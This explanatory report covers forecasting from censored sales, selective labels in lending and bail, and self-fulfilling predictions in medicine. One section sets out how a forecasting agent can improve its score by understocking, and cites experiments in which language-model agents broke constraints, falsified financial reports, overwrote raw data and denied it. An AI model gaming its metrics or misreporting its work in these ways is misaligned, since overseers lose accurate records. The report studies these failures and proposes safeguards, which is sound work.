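| Data | Outcomes censored | Width of each model's range | Could the data rank the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a full-time job | 56.3% | 0.138 to 0.150 | no |
| Customers leaving a music service | 22.4% | 0.059 to 0.071 | no |
| Early mortgage repayment | 0.4% | 0.0011 to 0.0014 | yes |

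For one of the models on the job data, the weighted score was 0.158, but the true score could have been anywhere from 0.145 to 0.287. Calculating the range for the difference between two models directly made it 80–92% narrower than combining their separate ranges, but this was enough to rank the models only in the mortgage data. A shop that sensibly sells out one day in four hides a similar share of outcomes to the music service. It may therefore be unable to rank two good forecasters on outcomes above its usual limit unless it can justify an assumption about how that limit was set.

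| Score | What the log must contain | Condition on the limit | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellout Brier score | Stated sellout probability, sellout flag | The forecaster knew it in advance | How far demand exceeded the limit |
| Censored log score | Forecast distribution, sales, limit, flag | Unrelated to demand, given the forecaster's information | How the forecast spreads its probability above the limit |
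| Cut-off CRPS | Forecast distribution, sales, limit, flag | Same as for the log score | Everything above the limit |
| Cut-off quantile score | Forecast quantile, sales, limit | Same as for the log score | Differences between quantiles above the limit |
| Weighted Brier score | Stated probability of exceeding a level, sales, flag, chance of each limit | Same, and some chance of a limit above that level on every type of day | Levels that no limit exceeds |
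| Best and worst case | Forecast, sales, limit, flag; a ceiling on demand for the CRPS | None | The ranking, when the range of differences includes zero |

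## Can a system raise its score by choosing what is seen?

The scores in the last section reward honest forecasts when someone else sets the limit. An agent that sets its own limit can forecast honestly and still improve its score by stocking less. Suppose daily demand is again 50, 100 or 150 units with equal probability, each sale earns $3 and each unsold unit costs $1. The table shows average results for an agent that always states the true distribution. Lower scores are better.

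| Stock | Sellout Brier score | Censored log score | Cut-off CRPS | Recorded profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $3 |
| 100 | 0.222 | 0.64 | 11.1 | $233 |
| 150 | 0.222 | 1.10 | 22.2 | $250 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.10 | 22.2 | $200 |

An agent that stocks one unit and predicts a sellout with certainty is right every day. It gets a perfect score on all three measures, but the shop earns almost nothing. No stock level scores worse than 150 units, which is the most profitable level. The sellout Brier score also reaches zero when the agent stocks 200 units, because they never sell out.

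For any given limit, honesty still gives the best average score, but that average also depends on how predictable the record is. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that all strictly proper scores give better averages when the true probabilities are more extreme. A low limit makes the probabilities more extreme because it merges every level of high demand into a single outcome, a sellout.

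The agent in the table, unlike an agent in spiral-down, knows the demand distribution perfectly, so a better estimate of demand wouldn't change its incentive.

### Three routes to a low limit

An agent can end up with low limits without planning to. If its developers train it with a reward that includes the forecast score, it will try various orders, and the lower ones will tend to bring higher rewards, so training will make them more common.

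Selection can have the same effect on agents that never learn from their scores. Suppose a retailer tries 20 agents, a few of which happen to stock very little. If the retailer keeps the agents with the best recorded accuracy and copies them to all its shops, it will spread understocking.

The third route is deliberate choice. An agent that can plan and knows how the retailer will score it could work out that a small order makes the forecast easy. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data, which it couldn't influence, might start to use its influence after deployment.

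If an agent deliberately chooses what is seen in order to raise its score, its written reasoning might show this. But training and selection can produce the same orders without any reasoning about the score, so a reviewer who finds no sign of intent hasn't ruled out the problem.

### When a forecast influences the decision

Economists have studied a more general version in which an expert forecasts the result of each possible action, a decision-maker picks one action, and everyone sees only its result. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the score treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best can't rely on a single expert to be honest.

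Hudson retells their example, which also works with two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time 50% of the time and supplier B 25% of the time. A shop asks an expert for both probabilities, buys from the supplier with the higher one, and uses the Brier score to grade the expert's forecast for that supplier. An honest expert sends the shop to A and averages 0.25. If the expert falsely says A is on time only 20% of the time, the shop buys from B, and the expert's honest forecast for B averages 0.1875. The lie improves the expert's score and gives the shop the worse supplier. The original example uses the log score, with the same result.

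*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that honesty is strictly the best strategy for a market of experts only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the shop would never buy from B. Two experts who disagree only about B would then expect the same score from any given report, so the same report would be best for both, even though their honest reports differ. For a single expert, this requirement has rare exceptions.

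The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being taken and also divide each score by the probability of the action taken, which is a form of inverse-probability weighting. In the table, the shop buys from the better-looking supplier 90% of the time and from the other supplier 10% of the time.

| Rule | Honest expert's average score | Lying expert's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking supplier | 0.250 | 0.188 |
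| 90% and 10%, no weights | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| 90% and 10%, weighted | 0.438 | 0.528 |

When the scores are weighted, an honest forecast gets the lower score. The false forecast for A now counts fully, because the shop sometimes buys from A and multiplies the score by ten when it does. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

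This honesty requires the shop to sometimes use the worse supplier, B, which lowers the shop's on-time rate from 50% to 47.5%. If it uses B only 1% of the time, the rate is 49.75%, but the score for each of B's deliveries is multiplied by 100. One on-time delivery from B would then add 56 to an honest expert's score, which averages 0.44. Hudson objects that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

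Stock levels are an easier case than suppliers. A shop only needs to place high orders on randomly chosen occasions, because sales from a high order also show what it would have sold with less stock.

### Paying for the result instead

If the decision-maker won't act at random, the alternative is to reward good results. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the recommendation. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while another leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest prediction averages 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert will recommend the bad action.

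They prove that payments which never favour a worse recommendation amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, the expert could state an expected profit m and receive

m × y − m²/2,

where y is the actual profit. If the true expected profit is μ, the average payment is mμ − m²/2. This is highest when m equals μ, where it comes to μ²/2. An expert who expects a profit of 10 from one action and 6 from another can therefore average 50 by recommending the first, but only 18 by recommending the second.

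Such payments can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the expected profit of the recommended action, but not about other features of the outcome, such as its spread. Rewarding honesty about those features too would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results.

For example, suppose the owner of the shop in the first table pays the agent the recorded profit, minus a charge for each unit of cut-off CRPS. If the charge is above $1.50, the agent does best by stocking 100 units instead of 150. Above $7.50, it does best by stocking 50, and the score then contains no information about demand.

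Related research covers forecasts that change the outcome itself, such as public predictions about the stock market. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable score can make the best-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no question arbitrarily close to accurate. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, and in the paper's simulations the error often exceeded 5–10%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that the usual proper scores generally fail for such forecasts, and proposes two repairs that work under extra conditions. A shop's forecast affects its order and therefore its recorded sales, though not demand, so scores based on those sales have a similar weakness.

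### Experiments with learning systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems would change their own data to improve a metric. In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

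Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which makes small adjustments after each error, kept predicting values close to zero. The researchers then trained many systems in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. In large populations, the systems often learned to make the false prediction. The metric was the same in both cases, so the selection step caused the change.

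In a second test, selection wasn't necessary. An agent played a game in which cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it one point in the next round. The researchers trained it to value only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Q-learning, a common training method, still produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agents tended to repeat their moves, so they were often cooperating again when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and training wrongly credited the later move.

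Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change its readers' interests and drive some readers away. Selecting recommenders by accuracy raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers sooner. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the results show that selection can strengthen them but not how large they are in real services.

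Their remedy was to rotate the systems through separate copies of the environment, so that each system's changes benefited the next one. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. It also wouldn't stop an agent from understocking to improve its score, because a low order makes the same day's forecast easier.

Hudson's experiment comes closer to a forecaster that influences a decision. A model predicted the results of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Training rewarded accuracy on the chosen action and accounted for how each prediction affected the choice. The model became more accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all eight rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the worse the model's prediction for an action, the more training pushed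 it to steer the decision-maker away from that action. In a shop, a similar agent would avoid the high stock levels where its forecasts are least accurate.

### Tests with language models

Recent tests show that agents built on language models sometimes break rules or falsify records to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios in which an agent can improve a performance figure by violating an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the outcome and another that only states the ideal figure. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own actions unethical.

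*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models acted as financial managers for a company with two years of profits followed by three of losses. Some falsified their reports, and when they did, they often overwrote the raw data as well. Qwen3 overwrote the data every time it falsified a report. Three of the four models denied changing the data even when the researchers showed them the evidence.

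These agents altered records or broke explicit constraints. An agent that understocks to get a better score doesn't need to do either. Every sale and sellout in its log is real, so checks for tampering would not detect the understocking.

No published test appears to isolate this behaviour in language models. Such a test would have to let a model set the limit, score its forecasts on the resulting record, and compare its orders with those of an identical model that sees the same sales data but is scored against full demand. Without that comparison, a low order could instead reflect caution or a bad forecast.

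### Separating the forecaster from the buyer

Letting one system forecast and another place the orders does not solve the problem, because the forecast still influences the order. Suppose the buyer in the first example stocks the 75% quantile of whatever distribution the forecaster states. An honest forecast leads to an order of 150 and a cut-off CRPS of 22.2. If the forecaster says demand is always 50, the buyer orders 50, the shop sells out every day, and the score is zero, the best possible. Separating the roles makes matters worse in one respect, because the forecaster now has to lie to get the low order.

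A forecaster may have a stake in the decision, such as a bonus for low storage costs. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) developed scores that make honesty worthwhile for such experts. According to Chen, Kash and colleagues, these scores compensate the expert for decisions it dislikes. In Boutilier's model, as in a shop, the decision doesn't affect the quantity being forecast. But the scorer has to see that quantity afterwards, and a shop that sells out can't see how much more it would have sold.

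Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by its own score minus the other's. A more predictable record then helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. Suppose one forecaster is honest, the other says demand is always 50, and the buyer follows whichever forecast implies more profit. The buyer orders 150, and the false forecast scores 50 while the honest one scores 22.2, where lower is better. If both had lied, either could have gained 27.8 points by switching to the truth.

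In Hudson's toy experiment, this kind of training prevented the loss of overall accuracy and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model could make the same mistake, which would go undetected because the difference between their scores would be zero. The method gives a strict incentive for honesty only about the action taken, so forecasts of demand above the limit remain unchecked.

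Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) extend the idea to the choice of which outcomes to distinguish in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*. In their example, a company values an old software system at 7.6 and an update at 7.45, so it should keep the old one. If a forecast merges minor and major failures into one outcome, the old system's value becomes 7.1 and the update's becomes 7.8, so the company chooses the update. They prove that no score can reliably make a single agent reveal such distinctions. Their solution is to reward a second agent for splitting an outcome in a way that changes the decision, and to penalise the first agent.

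A second agent could similarly challenge a forecast of just "at least 51 units" if distinguishing 100 from 150 would change the order. But the agent would still need a sound basis for distinguishing them, and a log cut off at 51 doesn't provide one.

### Judging by profit

As in the A/B tests described earlier, missed sales lower recorded profit even when nobody counts them, so recorded profit in the first table is highest at the best stock level. Paying the agent a share of profit therefore removes its reason to understock, as long as the lost margin is the only harm.

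Unmet demand often does harm, since a customer who finds empty shelves may not return and patients suffer when a clinic runs out of medicine. The owner then has to add a penalty for unmet demand, which requires estimating that demand. The GPU system of Chen, Huang and Liu uses such a penalty, and removing it raised the mean absolute error by 55% to 115% on the three traces. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, as described earlier, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size.

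If the agent supplies any part of the shortage estimate, it gains a new way to raise its score. The estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation, as shown earlier, so the agent could lower its penalty by stating a smaller one. Someone else has to provide that number. Profit also doesn't measure the accuracy of the agent's demand forecasts, which matters if other people use them to plan staffing or production.

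### Letting an outsider set the limit

If an outsider sets the limit without looking at the forecast, the agent can't influence what the record shows, but the shop loses the benefit of the forecast. In the earlier example of quiet and busy days, a shop that uses the forecast should stock 100 on quiet days and 150 on busy ones, and leftovers and missed sales then cost it an average of $41.70 a day. Without the forecast, it should stock 150 every day, which raises the average cost to $50 a day.

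The outsider can avoid most of this cost by setting the limit to 150 only on randomly chosen days. Doing so on one day in 20 costs the shop an average of about 42 cents a day. The scorer must then count only the chosen days, because the agent could still improve its score on the others by ordering less. The agent must also submit each forecast before it learns whether that day was chosen.

Only this remedy, of the three, tests the demand forecast itself against demand the agent couldn't hide. But it is slow, because one day in 20 gives about 18 scored days a year for each product, too few to detect a modest bias unless the scorer can combine results from many products.

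## Does the same problem arise in lending, bail and medicine?

A lender must grant a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it, and a judge must release a defendant before trial to find out whether they come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines whether a case has a label, meaning the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

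A model's own scores can also determine which outcomes are available to evaluate it, as the decisions of the bakery's agent do. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that scores each applicant and receives the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold.

### What a refusal leaves in the record

A sellout at least puts a lower bound on demand, but a refused loan leaves it entirely open whether the applicant would have defaulted. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications and approves 800, of which 40 end in default. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 refused applicants might have defaulted, so the default rate would have been between 4% and 24% if the bank had approved everyone. This range has an upper limit without further assumptions, unlike the range for hidden demand, because each loan can default only once.

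The bank also has no warning equivalent to the sellout flag, which a shop sees every day if it stocks far too little. If the bank wrongly refuses everyone in some occupation, it sees no sign of its mistake, and its default rate may look excellent.

Refusing more people can improve a model's score too. If three groups of equal size repay with probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50%, a model that predicts those probabilities correctly has an average Brier score of 0.153 when the bank lends to everyone. If the bank lends only to the safest group, the score improves to 0.048.

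### What the judge saw and the data omit

Decision-makers refuse people they expect to do badly, so the missing outcomes are probably worse than the recorded ones. An analyst can correct for this if the data contain everything that influenced the decision, but often they don't.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge detains 20 who gave evasive answers at the hearing and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss their court date. An analyst who has only the records would expect 10% of the detained defendants, or two people, to have missed court if released. If the judge was right about those 20, ten of them might have missed court, and the rate for the whole group would be 18% instead of 10%. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would predict 10% for the whole group, and that prediction would look accurate when tested on released defendants.

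*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that existing methods for such data generally assume this problem doesn't exist. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only if the recorded data account for the link between release and outcome and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. When the judge knows more than what was recorded, the paper can give only a range, and only for certain measures of error.

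One answer is to record more of what the decision-maker sees. In *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers had all the information available to the judges, including the sworn statements describing each arrest, which makes the first condition plausible there. The condition would be harder to defend in a court where the judge also watches the defendant speak.

### Borrowing the most lenient judge's cases

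Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed another answer, called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges get comparable groups of 100 defendants.

| Judge | Released | Released and missed court | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Strict | 70 | 12 | 30 |

To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, an analyst takes these steps:

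1. Take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all in the record.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Detain the riskiest 20 on paper, which leaves 70 released, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 70 missed court.

If 11 of the riskiest 20 missed court, then 9 of the remaining 70 did. The algorithm's 9 is lower than the strict judge's 12, but with only 100 cases each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

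This comparison doesn't require the data to include everything the judges saw, because it uses only real outcomes. But it tests a combination of the lenient judge and the algorithm, since the ten people the lenient judge detained stay detained. An algorithm working alone might have released some of them. Suppose the 70 defendants it rates safest include four of those ten, and 8 of the other 66 missed court. We don't know how many of the four would have missed court, so the algorithm's total would be between 8 and 12, at worst equal to the strict judge's.

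Contraction can't test a release rate above 90%, just as a shop's records can't show demand above its highest stock level. The result also depends on how many cases the most lenient judge handled and whether cases were assigned to judges at random. If that judge got easier cases, the algorithm would look better than it is.

### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained an algorithm on records from New York City, where judges decided whether to release about 758,000 defendants between 2008 and 2013. The main outcome was failure to appear in court.

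Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Calculating this failure rate doesn't require guessing hidden outcomes, because it covers only released defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also used contraction to show that the algorithm could outperform stricter judges.

Their headline figures come from simulating an algorithm that makes all the decisions. It could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These figures rest on a stronger assumption than contraction does, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records, and evasive defendants like those in the earlier example would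 make these estimates wrong. The gains are therefore less certain than the finding about the riskiest 1%.

### Using several decision-makers at once

Contraction relies mainly on one judge's cases. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use every judge's cases by treating the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The assigned judge affects whether a defendant goes free, but if the court assigns judges at random, the assignment is unrelated to how risky the defendant is.

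Each judge's record gives a range for the share of all defendants who would miss court if released. The lower end is the share if none of the detained defendants would have missed court, and the upper end is the share if all of them would have. For the two judges above, the ranges are 20% to 30% and 12% to 42%. Because the two groups of defendants are comparable, both ranges must contain the true figure. It therefore lies between 20% and 30%, and the strict judge's record does not narrow it further. A third judge who released 80 people, 8 of whom missed court, would have a range of 8% to 28%, which would narrow the answer to between 20% and 28%.

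These ranges allow judges to use any private information. To get a single number, Chen, Li and Mao need another assumption. Write D for release (1 or 0), Y for missing court and Z for the judge. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the share who would miss court is then

Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases. In the example this is (20 − 12)/(90 − 70), or 40%.

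But the lenient judge's record shows the figure can't exceed 30%. The formula fails because it assumes the extra people a lenient judge releases are, on average, as risky as everyone else. In the example they are riskier, as one would expect if judges detain the most worrying defendants first. Chen, Li and Mao themselves call the assumption very strong and often implausible.

Both versions were tested on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. Ten simulated loan officers, who differed in strictness and were influenced by a hidden factor related to repayment, reviewed the loans, and the outcomes of those they refused were deleted. Both versions generally predicted repayment better than a model trained only on the remaining loans, and their advantage grew as the hidden factor mattered more. The version based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the stronger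 assumption was true, perhaps because the formula divides by a difference that is hard to estimate. Inverse-probability weighting, which used only the recorded features, did about as well as no correction.

A real lender had already approved all 10,459 loans in the test, so the data include nobody that lender refused.

### Reject inference

Many lenders apply a single scoring rule to everyone, so they have no lenient loan officer to learn from. They have long relied on reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build the next scoring model. Three versions are common:

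- Extrapolation fits a model to the approved loans, predicts the outcomes of the refused ones, and then refits the model to both.
- Augmentation gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, which is a form of inverse-probability weighting.
- Parcelling groups applicants by credit score and assumes that refused applicants default at the same rate as approved ones in their group, or at a multiple of it.

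None of these methods shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Extrapolation trains a model partly on its own predictions. Augmentation can't help with types of applicants the lender never approves. Parcelling assumes that refused applicants default at some multiple of the rate for approved applicants in the same group, but the lender's records can't show which multiple is right. If approved applicants in a group default at 10%, a multiple of 1.5 gives 15% for the refused ones, and a multiple of 3 gives 30%.

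Reject inference methods have a poor record. Hand and Henley argued in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that they can't work reliably without extra information or assumptions about the refused applicants. Crook and Banasik tested this in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (2004). They used data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, so they could hide the weaker applicants' outcomes and compare the results with the actual outcomes. Even when they treated a large share of applicants as refused, they found only modest room to improve on a model built from approved loans alone.

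A lender can get the missing information by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This is the lending equivalent of a probe, and the lender loses money on the extra defaults.

### Filling in labels for bail and child protection

Researchers who train models on bail data must also choose how to fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five methods and finds that the choice of method changes the predictions more than the type of model does. The most serious charge and the type of attorney were among the three most important features with all five methods, so a reviewer who looked only at which features mattered most could miss how far the predictions differed.

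*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) concentrates on cases that never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Weighting can't help with these cases, so a model can only extrapolate from other defendants. The paper proposes trusting the experts where they nearly always agree. If a model of the experts' decisions puts the chance of observing an outcome below 5%, the method treats the experts' prediction as the true outcome.

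The researchers tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. Adding the experts' labels barely changed overall performance, mainly because the model could rarely predict with confidence that staff would dismiss a call. The researchers then altered the data so that staff confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated cases gave some of the dismissed calls high risk scores, and testing it on investigated cases didn't reveal the fault.

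That second test was set up so that the experts were right. If they share a false belief, the method copies it into both the training data and the test. The method also doesn't address information that only the experts saw, though De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it doesn't make that problem worse.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Granting a loan mostly reveals whether the applicant will repay. But a medical decision usually changes what happens to the patient, so acting on a prediction can help make it true.

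*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients whom it would have helped.

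An invented example shows how this affects the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who survived higher than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
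|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model appears to have improved. The hospital knows who survived, so no outcome is hidden, but it doesn't know who would have survived with treatment.

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose that without treatment 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack, and that giving the high-risk patients a drug cuts their number of heart attacks to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the treatment worked. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

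Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC is good news. They consider a simple case with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The 2023 preprint of their paper sets out the combinations:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
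| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The results don't depend on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a good validation study is no protection.

Calibration is more informative but still can't distinguish a useful model from a harmful one. In the cancer example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, and only 30% now survive, so a calibration check would detect a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after it is introduced only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose calibration, as a harmful one does. If the hospital responds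 by refitting the model, the new version will correctly predict 30% survival and give doctors a stronger reason to withhold treatment.

They recommend judging such models by their effect on treatment decisions and patients' health. A randomised trial can measure this effect by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related arrangement for a model that predicts hospital readmission, in which some patients don't receive the treatment the model recommends so that researchers can collect data. Withholding the treatment is an ethical problem if it works.

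A trial measures the average effect on a group, but it can't show what would have happened to a particular person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in bail, nobody can tell how many detained defendants would have offended if released, unless they make further assumptions, such as that detention never causes an offence. The paper describes an alternative that scores the harm of each final outcome and of detention itself, then compares decision rules by their total harm, much as a shop can compare stocking rules by profit.

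### Asking experts what would have happened

Doctors can't run a trial for every decision to end life support. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue treatment. If they stop because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies, and the death makes the prediction look correct in the hospital's records even if the patient could have recovered.

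*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive and 342 did not recover. The other 1,429 died before anyone could tell whether they would have recovered, 867 after life support ended and 562 after organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

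Three to five experts had reviewed a summary of each of those 1,429 cases for an earlier study. They estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories from no chance to more than 50%. Shen and colleagues converted each answer to a number, usually the top of its range, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

They then scored prediction models on the patients with clear outcomes, using the AUC and the Brier score. For the other patients, they measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate. The table shows some results for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and for a neural network that they could pull towards the experts' estimates by different amounts.

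| Model and training data | AUC, clear outcomes | Brier, clear outcomes | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, clear outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, others assumed to have no chance | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost, others given experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, clear outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate pull | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
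| Neural network, strong pull | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC hardly changes between these models, so it can't be used to choose among them. The predictions of the two models trained only on clear outcomes differed from the experts' by about 40 percentage points on the remaining patients. Those two models were trained on a group in which 68% recovered, a problem similar to in-stock-only scoring.

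Moving the network's predictions closer to the experts' made them worse for patients whose outcomes were clear. The network pulled most strongly toward the experts' predictions had a Brier score of 0.407, worse than the 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance. It predicted a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including many who recovered. Even the moderate version scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 68% would have.

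Distance from the experts' estimates is also a doubtful target. XGBoost came closer to those estimates when trained on labels that gave every patient with an unclear outcome no chance than when trained on the experts' own averages. So did the two other kinds of model that Shen and colleagues tested this way. Most of the experts' estimates were very low, so the measure rewards pessimism, which can lead doctors to stop treatment too early.

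The experts also disagreed often. For 686 of the 1,429 patients, some experts put the chance of recovery above 1%, an important threshold in these decisions, while others put it at 1% or below. The way Shen and colleagues converted the categories to numbers mattered much less, since other conversions didn't change the main comparison between models.

The paper doesn't take the experts' estimates as the truth, and it warns that its results may reflect practice at one hospital. Experts may also share the beliefs that led doctors to end treatment. If such patients are rarely treated long enough to recover, few experts will have seen one recover. The experts' estimates can reveal that two models with the same AUC make very different predictions for these patients, but not which model is right.

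| | Sellout | Selective label | Altered outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A shop sells all 60 units | A bank refuses a loan | A hospital withholds treatment |
| What the record shows | Demand was at least 60 | Nothing about repayment | What happened without treatment |
| What stays hidden | How far demand exceeded 60 | Whether the applicant would have repaid | What would have happened with treatment |
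| What an analyst must assume | The limit was unrelated to demand, given the recorded information | Random assignment to decision-makers, or data that include everything they saw | Comparable treated and untreated patients, or sound expert judgement |
| Methods from existing records | Tobit, Kaplan–Meier, censored scores | Contraction, ranges from several decision-makers, weighting | Comparison of similar patients, expert review |
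| Methods that collect new data | Randomly raised limits | Random approval of some refusals | Randomised trials, patients held out from the model |

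## Do current tests of AI stock-keeping agents hide demand from them?

The software behind a simulated shop generates every customer, so it can count those who go unserved after a sellout, which a real shop cannot do. Test designers can hide this unmet demand from an AI agent, as a real shop's sales records would, and still use it to score the agent.

No published benchmark for language models appears to both hide unmet demand from the agent and score its demand forecasts. Some show the agent all the demand, including what it failed to serve. Others hide the unmet demand but score only the money the agent makes.

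### Agents that see every missed sale

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems. Each problem follows one product for about 50 periods. The agent starts with five past demand figures, orders stock every period and loses any sale it can't meet. After each period it sees the full demand, even if it ran out of stock.

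The score is the agent's profit divided by the profit from serving every customer with no stock left over. A loss counts as zero. In the table, the classical rule sets stock from the mean and standard deviation of past demand, and the language model is Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classical rule alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 0.501 |
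| Rule recommends, model orders | 0.538 |

When deliveries were reliable, the best combination was for the model to forecast and the rule to place the orders. When some orders never arrived, the model did better if it placed the final order, because it could detect that a shipment was missing. With GPT-5 Mini, all three methods that used the model scored about 0.46.

The model's forecasts helped most when demand clearly rose or fell. In one problem, average demand jumps from 100 to 200 units in period 16. An agent with 120 units in stock then sees demand of around 200 and can double its order at once. In a real shop, it would see only sales of 120 and a sellout, which could also happen if demand were 125.

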